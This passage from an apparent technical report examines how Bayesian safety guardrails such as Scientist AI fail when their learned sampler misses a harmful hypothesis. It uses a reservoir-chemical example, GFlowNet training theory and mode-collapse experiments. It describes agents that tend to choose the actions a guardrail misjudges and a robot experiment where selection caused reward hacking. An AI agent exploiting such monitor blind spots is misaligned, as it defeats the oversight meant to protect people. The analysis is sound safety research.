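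The averaging rule shows why both matter. If ε is the missed mass, the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that the sampler never produces, then

full average = (1 − ε) × average over S + ε × average over the missed hypotheses

For the reservoir this gives 0.9 × 0.0017 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.0615, which is the correct average. If C had predicted as little harm as A and B, missing it would have made almost no difference.

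The excluded hypotheses can hold much of the posterior probability even when each exclusion looks reasonable. Greenberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 20 variables and 200 observations, in which the search space kept the most probable 60 percent of the possible causes of each variable. The probability that it kept all the true causes of a given variable averaged 90 percent. The probability that it kept them for all 20 variables was therefore about 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so by this rough estimate 88 percent of the posterior probability lay outside the search space.

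The equivalence holds for only one set of data at a time, because a Bayesian's prior stays fixed as data arrive, while a sampler may reach different hypotheses after each retraining.

### What can bring a hypothesis back

If the sampler missed C and a biologist suggests it, the system can score C immediately and assign its proper posterior of 0.10. The average probability of harm then rises from 0.0017 to 0.0615 without new data.

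If C's prior is zero, its score is zero whatever its likelihood. If each of the next 100 treatments left a trace of toxin, the evidence would favour C over A by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but C's posterior would still be zero. Only a change to the prior can raise it, and Bayes' rule does not make such changes.

More computing or a new training run may also recover a missed hypothesis. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* describes a 2026 experiment in which a sampler reached only one of the 32 separate regions of a test problem. Retrained with one setting changed, it reached all 32 but visited them in the wrong proportions. The paper measures the probability lost through both unreached regions and wrong proportions, and by that measure the original and retrained samplers were almost equally far off. But wrong proportions are easier to repair for a guardrail that can score each hypothesis,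 because once C has turned up, its score shows how much weight it should have.

Greenberg and colleagues propose a sampler that changes its search space as it runs. It adds and removes possible arrows at random, and is more likely to add an arrow if the diagrams that the arrow makes possible have high posterior probability. In their simulations, it outperformed competing methods on large classes of diagrams. The approach works because the excluded diagrams have scores above zero, which the sampler can use to determine when to include them.

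New data alone may not bring back a missed hypothesis such as C. The data can raise C's score, but the score has no effect until someone or something proposes C.

Proposing a hypothesis also helps only if the system can score it accurately. In the Scientist AI design, a neural network may have to estimate the likelihoods too, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate them for detailed hypotheses that are hard to calculate with. Their example is quantum physics, whose equations take too much computation to apply directly to large systems, so the network would come to favour the rougher theories of chemistry. Similarly, a detailed account of how algae cells burst could be proposed and still get too low a posterior.

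### When the truth is not on the list

Statisticians describe such situations with standard terms that José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced in 1994, in which M stands for the list of models under comparison. As *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains, a problem is *M-closed* if one of the models on the list is true, although nobody knows which. It is *M-complete* if the true model is not on the list but people can still state it or a good approximation to it. They may have left it out because it is too hard to use, as a comparison of chemical theories might leave out quantum physics. A problem is *M-open* if the true model is not on the list and people cannot write it down, because doing so is too difficult or they lack the time or expertise.

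Standard methods tend to assume the closed case, where the true model is on the list. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that conventional Bayesian model averaging, the method behind the averaging rule, makes this assumption. If the true model isn't on the list, the weights become hard to interpret. A posterior of 0.10 for C should mean a 10 percent chance that C is true, but it can't mean that if all the listed hypotheses are false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls this the main objection to using the method in M-open problems. It also cites the defence that an average of several wrong models can come closer to the truth than any one of them. That is a good reason to average when the aim is accurate prediction overall, but a weaker one for a guardrail, because if none of the models predicts a particular harm, neither does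 their average.

The theorems for Bayesian guardrails assume an M-closed problem, in which the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. If a guardrail's sampler misses that hypothesis, the guardrail compares only false ones, as it would in an M-open problem. More computing power can bring the sampler closer to a posterior that includes the truth, but if the truth has a prior of zero, the sampler only approximates more exactly a posterior that leaves it out.

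Data can't always show which case applies. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves this with a list that contains a single hypothesis, under which every outcome is a fair coin flip. The hypothesis is true in one possible world, while in the other an adversary chose a fixed outcome for each situation at random beforehand. As long as no situation comes up twice, data from the two worlds look exactly alike. With enough possible situations, repeats are so rare that no method can do much better than guess which world it is in. A learner that could return to the same situation would soon find out which world it is in, because the outcome would always repeat in the second world, but an AI system that acts in a changing world may seldom be able to return.

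### Whether a rich enough language solves the problem

One way to avoid zero priors is to let the system write its hypotheses in a language that can express almost anything. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives a formal account of Scientist AI. The system's hypotheses are causal models written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. Every such model gets a prior above zero, with shorter ones strongly favoured. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis to argue that this class of models contains a correct one. The thesis holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so every known scientific model would be expressible.

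This is a good answer to the example of a language with no terms for living things. But it doesn't show that the class contains the whole truth about the world, which may go beyond known science. The 2016 thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* similarly calls realizability a weak assumption if the class contains every computable environment. It also acknowledges that real agents, unlike those in its framework, are part of the world they have to model.

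A class of all programs is somewhat useful even if none of them is exactly true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable hypotheses. AIXI's prediction errors stay bounded without realizability (the truth being in the class), but the existing proofs that it *acts* well require it. For an ideal predictor that averages over all programs, the total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any given program by at most the program's length. Disasters can still happen within this bound. Suppose a 100-bit program correctly puts the probability of some harm at 0.60 while the average puts it at 0.001. Each time the harm occurs, the average's error is about 9 bits larger than the program's, so the bound allows at least ten such harms.

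The argument also doesn't address how to find the right hypothesis. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. A trained sampler does much better than blind search when good hypotheses resemble those it has already found, but C may resemble none of them. A richer language makes the search harder because it adds many more hypotheses. A hypothesis that the system could not express before may become expressible but have too low a prior, or the sampler may never find it. A limit on the length of what the network can write would again give any longer hypothesis a prior of zero.

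Another approach is to accept hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* uses a framework in which each hypothesis leaves some things open, and an adversary may choose those in any way consistent with the hypothesis. The true hypothesis then only has to be right about what it specifies. For the reservoir, it might specify that killing a dense bloom releases toxins, but leave open the weather and the behaviour of other AI systems.

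*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the first working agent based on a related theory. The agent keeps a set of imprecise hypotheses and picks the action with the best worst-case expected result. In a test where the odds themselves were unknown, its worst-case losses relative to the best possible choice were smaller than those of standard learning agents. So far it handles only simple decisions with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. A guardrail of this kind might block many harmless actions, because the less a hypothesis specifies, the worse its worst case can be. The system would also still have to find the partial hypothesis about the algae.

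### Causes and possible remedies

| What is wrong | Typical cause | Would more data help? | Remedies that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can't express the hypothesis, or gives it a prior of zero | The language lacks the terms, or designers excluded the hypothesis | No | A richer language; partial hypotheses; probability reserved for unstated hypotheses; checks for a poor fit to the data |
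| The prior is so low that the credible set leaves the hypothesis out | The hypothesis takes many bits to write down, or α is too large | Yes, if the data favour it over its rivals | A smaller α; a language that can state it more briefly |
| The posterior is substantial, but the sampler never draws the hypothesis | Training never reached that mode | Not unless something proposes the hypothesis | More computing; a new training run; a supply of known theories; a search aimed at harm |
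| The sampler draws the hypothesis with details wrong | Training did not explore the mode closely enough | Only if the data bear on the wrong detail | More computing spent near the hypothesis; confidence intervals; a stricter threshold |

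## Why can a missed hypothesis go unnoticed?

A guardrail can only weigh the hypotheses that its sampler draws. If the sampler never draws C, the posteriors of A and B become 0.667 and 0.333, which sum to one just as a complete list would. The decision rules then return the following harm probabilities:

| Rule | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.0615 | 0.0017 |
| Posterior-times-harm | 0.60 | 0.003 |
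| Credible-set (α = 0.05) | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.01 | Reject | Approve |

Lowering α makes no difference, because a smaller α can only let in hypotheses the sampler has already drawn. The chemical doesn't look borderline either, since 0.0017 is about a sixth of the threshold.

The people running the system would normally look for problems in diagnostics such as the training loss and the spread of the system's estimates. But they calculate these diagnostics from the sampler's draws, which don't include C.

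### A training loss of zero

The usual way to train a GFlowNet is to reduce its trajectory balance loss, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced. A path is a complete sequence of steps by which the network builds a hypothesis *h*, and its loss is

loss(path) = (log [(*Z* × *P*F(path)) ÷ (*R*(*h*) × *P*B(path))])²

- *P*F(path) is the probability that the network takes this path, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps.
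- *R*(*h*) is the score of the finished hypothesis, its prior times its likelihood.
- *P*B(path) is the probability of following this path backwards when taking *h* apart. Several paths can lead to the same hypothesis, and these probabilities divide its score among them. For each hypothesis they add up to 1.
- *Z* is the network's estimate of the sum of all scores, a single number that it learns during training.

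If the loss is zero on every complete path, then *Z* × *P*F(path) = *R*(*h*) × *P*B(path) for each path to *h*. Summing over all paths to *h* gives *Z* × π(*h*) = *R*(*h*), where π(*h*) is the probability that the network draws *h*. Summing again over all hypotheses gives *Z* as the sum of all scores, because the probabilities π(*h*) sum to one. Therefore π(*h*) is exactly the posterior, as Whitammer and colleagues prove.

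Now suppose that the loss is zero only on the paths that the network takes. The second sum then covers only the hypotheses it draws, so *Z* is the sum of their scores. In the reservoir example, *Z* is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 instead of 0.10. *Z* × π is 0.09 × 0.667 = 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B, and both match the hypotheses' scores. The loss is therefore zero for both, and nobody can see that 0.09 is too low without already knowing the true sum. More generally, a theorem in *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the average loss over a network's own draws is zero, then under a mild condition the network reproduces the correct score of every hypothesis it can draw and implies a score of zero for all the others.

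Real networks seldom give a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. Suppose this one draws C once in a billion draws. The loss on the path to C is then very large, about 343, but C adds only about 0.0000003 to the average loss because the network takes that path so rarely. Developers who measured the loss on a million draws would have a 99.9 percent chance of never seeing the error.

Continued training pushes the network towards C, but only weakly. *Boosted GFlowNets* splits the average loss into a part from easy-to-reach modes and a part from hard-to-reach ones. The network usually fits the easy modes first. The remaining loss is the error on the hard modes multiplied by how often training visits them. As the network fits the easy modes better, more of its draws go to those modes and fewer go to the hard ones.

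The average loss can also fall because the network stops visiting the places where it makes errors, rather than because it corrects them. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) separates these two effects. Standard training updates the network only in the direction that corrects errors, but the network's draws still change as it learns, so a falling average doesn't prove that the errors are gone.

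Developers can train on a wider range of paths than the network would sample on its own, for instance by adding random steps. If the training procedure gives every path a probability above zero, an average loss of exactly zero guarantees the right distribution. But a path with a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled meets that condition, and the guarantee doesn't cover an average loss of 0.0000003.

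### Two directions of divergence

The KL divergence can also measure how far a sampler is from the posterior, and the result depends on the direction of the comparison. The reverse KL divergence averages ln(sampler's probability ÷ posterior) over the sampler's draws. Without C it is

0.667 × ln(0.667 ÷ 0.60) + 0.333 × ln(0.333 ÷ 0.30) = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105

The sampler never draws C, so C contributes nothing. The forward KL divergence averages ln(posterior ÷ sampler's probability) over the posterior. For C, this average includes the term 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0), so the divergence is infinite.

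A reverse divergence of 0.105 is small, about the same as for a sampler that drew C 26 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. That sampler would make a guardrail overcautious, whereas one that never draws C makes it approve the chemical. In general, a sampler that misses a share ε of the posterior and samples the rest in the right proportions has a reverse divergence of −ln(1 − ε), so missing half the posterior would give only 0.69.

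Whitammer and colleagues show that when a network trains on its own draws, as is standard, the trajectory balance loss changes its sampling probabilities, on average, in the same direction as minimizing the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence would reveal the missing mode, but estimating it directly requires draws from the true posterior, which the sampler was supposed to supply.

Developers can calculate even the reverse divergence only up to a constant, because the exact value depends on the true sum of scores. They can instead divide each drawn hypothesis's score by the sampler's probability of drawing it. This ratio is the same for every draw from a perfect sampler, but also for every draw from a sampler that misses C, where 0.06 ÷ 0.667 and 0.03 ÷ 0.333 are both about 0.09.

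Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove an upper bound on the sum of the two divergences. The bound is proportional to the square root of the product of the average training loss and a coverage factor, which is large if the sampler and the posterior disagree about paths that training rarely visits. The network that draws C once in a billion times has an average loss of about 0.0000003. If training had visited A, B and C equally often, a loss that low would guarantee a sum below 0.0015. But training followed the network's own draws, so the coverage factor is 500 million and the bound is about 2.6, while the actual sum is about 1.85. If training never visited C, the coverage factor would be infinite and the bound would be what Hu and colleagues call "valid but vacuous".

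Other losses penalize a dropped mode more heavily. *Beyond Squared Error* (2024) distinguishes *zero-avoiding* losses, which at their minimum give positive probability to every hypothesis with a positive score, from *zero-forcing* losses, which at their minimum give no probability to hypotheses with a score of zero. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) compares several losses on a grid with a mode in each of its four corners. Networks trained with losses based on the forward KL divergence, or on a compromise between forward and reverse KL, found more modes and found them sooner than networks trained with standard trajectory balance. A network trained with a loss that leaned further toward reverse KL got stuck in the first mode it found. The choice of loss therefore affects how readily a network spreads out, but training still calculates all of these losses on the paths it visits, so a mode it has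 never reached contributes nothing to them.

### Agreement without C

When several hypotheses fit the data, a Bayesian system can use the disagreement among them to measure the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Jain and colleagues use the posterior in this way. In the reservoir example, the standard deviation of the harm probability is about 0.18 with all three hypotheses, but only about 0.0009 without C, because A and B both predict very little harm. The guardrail therefore appears far more certain when it is missing C, the hypothesis that mattered.

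A confidence interval has the same problem. With 100 draws from A and B, a 95 percent interval for the average runs from about 0.0015 to 0.0019, and its upper end is still far below the threshold. With 10,000 draws, the interval is ten times narrower but surrounds the same wrong number. The interval measures the error from drawing a limited number of hypotheses, but not the error from drawing them from the wrong distribution.

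Bengio and colleagues chose the Bayesian approach for Scientist AI partly to avoid this kind of overconfidence. In their example, two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts harm. Ordinary training can settle on either one arbitrarily, whereas the Bayesian objective favours covering both. If a sampler misses a mode, the choice becomes arbitrary again, even though users have reason to think the system protects them from this.

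### Bad luck or a missed mode

A hypothesis can also be absent by chance. If a sampler draws a hypothesis with probability 0.01, the chance that it doesn't appear in 100 draws is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance falls below 1 percent after 500 draws and to one in a million after about 1,400. Extra draws take little compute once the network is trained, so misses due to chance are easy to fix. An accurate sampler draws C a tenth of the time, so 100 draws would almost always include it.

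If the sampler gives C zero probability, it will never draw C. If it gives C a probability of one in a billion, C will take a billion draws on average to appear.

We can't tell these cases apart from the draws alone. If none of 1,000 sampled hypotheses predicts serious harm, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the sampler produces such hypotheses less than 0.3 percent of the time (3 ÷ 1,000). This bound applies to the posterior only if the sampler is accurate, which is the point in doubt.

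The older Monte Carlo methods have a milder form of the problem. Under standard conditions they eventually reach every mode, but Jain and colleagues note that this can take exponentially longer when there are many variables and the modes are small and far apart. A run that has spent all its time around A and B can look as steady as one that has visited every mode.

### Selection by the agent

So far the example has treated the chemical as if someone had picked it at random. In practice, an agent proposes the action and looks for one that earns a high reward, which makes the guardrail's missed hypotheses more dangerous.

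Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, and the ten with the highest rewards are the only dangerous ones. A guardrail that detects and blocks nine of the ten leaves 91 actions. An agent that chose among these at random would pick the remaining dangerous action about 1.1 percent of the time, but an agent that chooses the highest reward picks it every time, so the guardrail prevents none of the harm.

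Even an agent that doesn't know about the gap and intends no harm will tend to choose misjudged actions if they tend to have high rewards among the actions that pass. High reward and danger often go together, as in the game where the levers with the highest rewards were the most likely to explode. At the reservoir, the dose that kills the most algae presumably brings the agent the highest reward, and under C it also releases the most toxin. If rewards were unrelated to danger, choosing by reward would leave the risk at 1.1 percent. An agent that can learn from the guardrail's past decisions might find such gaps faster, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems.

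This is related to the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They show that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. The highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), compares this with the "winner's curse" in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

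A filter can produce the same bias even with only one option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that would make an AI system worse by one unit. The test of the change is right on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. It accepts the change if the measured effect is positive, which happens about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 units on average.

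A guardrail combines the two, because the agent seeks the highest reward subject to a limit on estimated harm. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) studies a problem of this form, with cost in place of harm, and attributes the weakness of relying on estimated cost to the optimizer's curse. One safeguard it describes is to add a margin proportional to the estimate's standard deviation. This works if the standard deviation reflects the real uncertainty. Without C, the standard deviation is only 0.0009, so the margin would have to be almost nine standard deviations before the guardrail rejected the chemical.

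Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, and a guardrail that used the exact posterior would already include that correction. If its prior and likelihoods are sound, 0.0615 is the right probability of harm however the agent came to propose the chemical, unless the agent has information that the guardrail lacks. Selection doesn't invalidate the credible-set rule's bound either, because the bound covers every action at once. But both protections require C to be among the guardrail's hypotheses. Without C, the guardrail's error is small for actions where C predicts little harm and largest where C predicts the most.

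An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows the effect of selection, although its errors came from faulty predictions rather than missing hypotheses. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a control program propose several short movements at a time, while a checking program predicted what each would do. They added random errors, typically about 10 centimetres, to the checker's predictions of where objects would be. They then discarded every movement that the checker predicted to be unsafe and chose the one that best served the task from the rest. With 5 candidates at each decision, 95 of the chosen movements broke a safety rule, compared with 161 when there were 75 candidates at the same decisions. The checker had predicted all of these to be safe, so a stricter rule based on the same predictions would not have caught them.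 Part of the increase may have another cause, because the count leaves out 268 decisions at which the checker rejected all 5 candidates.

Overall, giving the robot 75 candidate movements instead of 1 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent in the main experiment. That experiment covered 60 tasks and three kinds of checker error, and the robot weighed safety and progress equally. With 75 candidates and an error-free checker, the share fell to 4.5 percent, so the checker's errors removed most of the safety benefit of having more options. Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements, instead of always taking the top one, recovered some of that benefit. For one kind of error, this reduced violations from 9.5 to 7.2 percent. But a guardrail that only approves or blocks actions cannot control how the agent chooses among them.

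### When a missed mode does no harm

The failure goes unnoticed only while everyone relies on the sampler's own draws. If someone else proposes C, the huge loss on its path immediately shows that the network had missed it. Researchers can measure how often the network misses hypotheses by running experiments in which they know all the modes beforehand. Comparisons with observed data may also sometimes reveal a missing hypothesis.

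Many missed hypotheses also make no difference to the decision. If the missed mass is ε, the averaging rule can't underestimate the probability of harm by more than ε. At a threshold of 0.01, that rule approves the chemical even with C included if C's posterior is below about 0.014, so missing C doesn't change the decision. A credible-set rule with a very small α is designed to account for much less probable hypotheses, so missing them is more likely to change its decision. If the missed hypotheses predict less harm than the ones found, missing them only makes the guardrail too cautious.

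A missed mode is also harmless if the sampler finds another hypothesis that predicts the same harm. Suppose it misses C but finds F, under which rotting algae use up the oxygen in the water and the sediment then releases metals. F has a posterior of 0.06 among the hypotheses found, and under F the probability of unsafe water is 0.50. The averaging rule returns about 0.03, the other two rules return 0.50, and all three reject the chemical. If C is true, they reject it for the wrong reason, but the water stays safe to drink.

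That protection applies only to actions that F and C agree on. If the agent next proposes using the same chemical in a storage tank with a dense bloom but no sediment, F predicts no harm, and the guardrail approves the action.

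## How often do learned samplers miss hypotheses in experiments?

On test problems where researchers already know all the good answers, learned samplers and language models have found anywhere from about 1 percent to all of them. Researchers need such problems to count what a sampler misses. They either build them by hand or choose ones small enough for a computer to list every possibility.

### Grids with known modes

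Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, trained GFlowNets on grids designed to mislead them. The network starts in one corner. At each step it either raises one coordinate by 1 or stops and collects the reward of the cell it has reached. The best cells lie in separate blocks near the corners, surrounded by cells with almost no reward. A region in the middle gives a twentieth of the top reward, which can trap a network that has found nothing better. The researchers counted each top-reward cell as a mode, so neighbouring cells in one block count separately. The hardest grid has about a million cells, of which 1,296 are top-reward cells, grouped in 16 blocks.

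They compared several ways of choosing the paths for training. In ordinary training, the network learns from its own draws. A second method adds a random step 1 percent of the time. A third, called replay, stores past draws and returns most often to those with the largest errors. The fourth adds a "Teacher", a second network that learns to propose cells where the first network's loss is high. These are the average numbers of best cells found over five runs:

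| Grid | Best cells | Ordinary training | Random steps | Replay | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, 128 per side | 676 | 645 | 555 | 669 | 676 |
| 2 dimensions, 256 per side | 2,601 | 734 | 673 | 2,055 | 2,453 |
| 4 dimensions, 16 per side | 81 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 51 |
| 4 dimensions, 32 per side | 1,296 | 17 | 24 | 47 | 247 |

On the second grid, the network could check 96,000 rewards during training, more than the number of cells. With ordinary training, it still found only 28 percent of the best cells. On the hardest grid, it found about 1 percent, and the Teacher raised this to 19 percent.

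Despite that improvement, the average error in the cells' probabilities barely fell, from 1.635 millionths with ordinary training to 1.634 millionths with the Teacher. For a guardrail that can correct wrong proportions by scoring, the number of modes found matters more than this average.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, explain why random steps help so little. Reaching a distant mode takes a long, specific sequence of steps, which both the network and the random steps are extremely unlikely to produce. In their example with two ring-shaped regions, a network trained with random steps concentrated on one ring and sampled the more distant one too rarely. They also show that a Teacher can focus unnecessarily on regions the main network already handles well.

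Their alternative also uses a second network, but trains it to avoid any object that the main network already draws often enough and to sample the rest according to reward. In their tests, the method found varied, high-reward objects faster than earlier methods. As with ordinary training, the proof that the second network samples correctly assumes a loss of zero on every path.

### Causal graphs

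Causal graphs are a closer test than grid cells, which don't explain anything. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduced a GFlowNet that samples causal graphs. On small graphs, it closely approximated the exact posterior. Such comparisons soon become impossible because the number of possible graphs grows so quickly. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸.

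Later work extended the method. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) also estimates how each cause produces its effect. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) uses the main network's losses to guide exploration, much as the Teacher does. It tests this approach on artificial data from a known causal graph.

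Knowing the true graph is less useful for detecting missed hypotheses than knowing the posterior. Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z. The graphs Z → Y → X and X ← Y → Z imply the same statistical relationships, so observations alone can't rule them out. A sampler that produced only the true graph would match it perfectly but miss the other two, which it should also have produced.

In October 2026, da Silva, Souza and Lahlou reported in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* that these networks still often fail on simple distributions with several modes. One of their examples is a line of 256 positions with a peak near each end. The network starts at position 1 and either stops or moves on at each position, so it has to move on 253 times to reach position 254. If it stopped with a probability of 1 percent at each position, only about 8 percent of its draws would get that far. At 5 percent, about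 two in a million would. A detailed hypothesis built piece by piece can be hard to reach for the same reason.

Their remedy divides the possibilities into groups and makes the sampler draw from each group separately. With the line cut into thirds, some draws have to end in the last third. A sampler without groups needed more than three times as many training steps to fit the line about as well. They also tried the method on causal graphs that allow for hidden common causes, grouping them by the number of connections, and it explored better and learned faster than the sampler without groups.

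These graph samplers could be checked against the exact posterior only on tiny graphs. For larger graphs, the experiments used an artificial distribution for which a formula gives the correct frequency of each connection. This check can miss serious errors. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between a graph that has two particular connections and a graph that has neither. A sampler that always included exactly one of the two connections, chosen by a coin flip, would give each connection the correct frequency of 50 percent but never produce either graph.

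### Guessing modes that nobody has visited

A neural network can do better than blind search if good hypotheses share parts. On the hardest grid, each axis has two good ranges of coordinates, and the 16 blocks are all the combinations of these ranges. Two blocks at opposite corners contain both ranges on every axis, so a network that had learned this pattern could work out where the other 14 were.

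Kim, Choi and colleagues argue that their Teacher generalizes in this way, whereas replay can return only to cells the network has already visited. On the hardest grid, the Teacher found 247 of the best cells and replay found 47. This supports their argument, though part of the gap could come from wider exploration rather than generalization. Even on this perfectly regular grid, the Teacher missed 81 percent of the best cells.

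In the reservoir example, a network might have learned a hypothesis in which a weedkiller kills water plants and the rotting plants foul the water. It could then build hypothesis C by replacing the plants with algae and adding the toxins. If all its successful hypotheses were about how fast chemicals break down, it would have no similar hypothesis to adapt.

### Language models that list explanations

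Scientist AI's hypotheses are partly in natural language, so evidence about language models, the systems behind chatbots, is also relevant. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on puzzles for which a computer had listed every valid answer. In one, the model learns which variables change when somebody disturbs a given variable, and must propose causal graphs that fit. The researchers usually asked for as many answers as there were valid ones.

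On small problems with six variables, the best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, each found at least 99 percent of the valid graphs. On a larger problem with 160 valid graphs, they found 71, 72 and 58 percent. Every answer they gave was valid, so they missed the rest only because they repeated answers.

Whether those scores are poor depends on whether the models could see their earlier answers, and the paper gives conflicting descriptions of this. If the draws were independent, even a perfect sampler would find only about 63 percent of 160 graphs in 160 draws, because some would repeat by chance. But the near-perfect scores on smaller problems would then be practically impossible, so the models probably did see their earlier answers and could have found all 160.

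A genetics puzzle whose answers are logical formulas was harder. At the top difficulty, the best model found 48 percent of the valid formulas. Tripling the number of draws changed two models' scores by less than 2 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by about 10. In a separate comparison, seven models found up to 61 percent of the formulas with at most three logical operators and none of the longer ones. When the researchers asked for formulas of specified lengths, four models found some of the longer formulas, but the best model found 17 percent of the longer formulas.

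A hypothesis such as C, which has more steps than its rivals, is therefore more likely to be missing than the average score suggests. However, *HypoSpace* counts all valid answers equally. A prior that favours short hypotheses would give the long formulas less weight, so the sampler would miss less posterior probability than the percentages imply.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) gave AI agents a task closer to research. It hid 351 causal effects in 15 artificial datasets, each with 53 to 65 variables and at least a million rows. The agents received only the data and an outcome to explain, such as whether a customer stops buying. An agent designed for the task found 51 percent of the effects, and the best other method found 40 percent.

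In 53 of its 172 misses, the agent never identified the relevant variable. These misses resemble missed modes. In the other 119, it found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong, like the hypothesis C′, in which the toxins level off at high doses. Effects that begin only above some threshold, or apply only to a subgroup, were among the hardest to find. Toxins that become dangerous only above a certain dose would be an example.

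The scoring required the stated size of an effect to be within 10 percent of the true size, though a guardrail could often tolerate a larger error. Missing 49 percent of the effects also doesn't mean missing 49 percent of the posterior probability, because the hidden effects were all true at once, whereas the hypotheses in a posterior are rivals. Doubling the number of variables from 50 to 100 lowered the agent's combined score for accuracy and coverage from 0.61 to 0.45.

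### Narrower answers after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a "base" model, and then use post-training to make it more helpful and accurate. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how post-training affects the variety of a model's answers. The study used Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, and collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks.

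The version trained to reason step by step kept 38 percent of the base model's variety in meaning, and the one trained to follow instructions kept 34 percent. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, kept 93 percent on average. The first two versions still varied their wording, so a list of their hypotheses could look more diverse than it was. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the variety.

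Some of this narrowing is desirable. On a set of short programming problems, 62 percent of the lost variety came from fewer wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, only about 17 percent did, and the rest was a loss of variety among correct answers. Narrowing harms a guardrail when the model drops one of several hypotheses that fit the data, but not when it drops hypotheses that the data contradict.

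*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in stories written by two other model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. After post-training, the larger models mostly wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones. Stories and programming problems are only indirect evidence about scientific hypotheses, but the same kinds of post-training could also narrow the range of hypotheses a model proposes.

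Asking a model for varied hypotheses doesn't reliably restore coverage. In a small trial reported in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026), a model proposed hypotheses to help match evidence to the right category. Telling the model to make its hypotheses diverse reduced their overlap, but as a set they led to the right category less often because the individual hypotheses were worse.

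### Different models with the same gaps

If one model misses C, another might propose it, so pooling several models works best when they miss different things. Suppose each of five models has a 30 percent chance of missing C. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all five share a gap that makes them miss C, perhaps because they learned from similar text. If each model still misses C 30 percent of the time overall, and their other misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is slightly above 20 percent. Adding more models with the same gap can't bring it below 20 percent.

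*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 language models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. The rest contained many less common images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, and did not form a second group.

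Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the measure of similarity. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 percent still passed the original study's main similarity threshold. Answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity remains. But neither study collected answers from people for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish the original claim.

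It matters for a guardrail whether the answers fall into two groups or consist of one dominant answer and many rare ones, because more draws can find C if it is among the rare answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied, but many of the rare images came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, 85 percent used a river, and few of the rare images remained.

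Evidence about mistakes is more directly relevant to pooling. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

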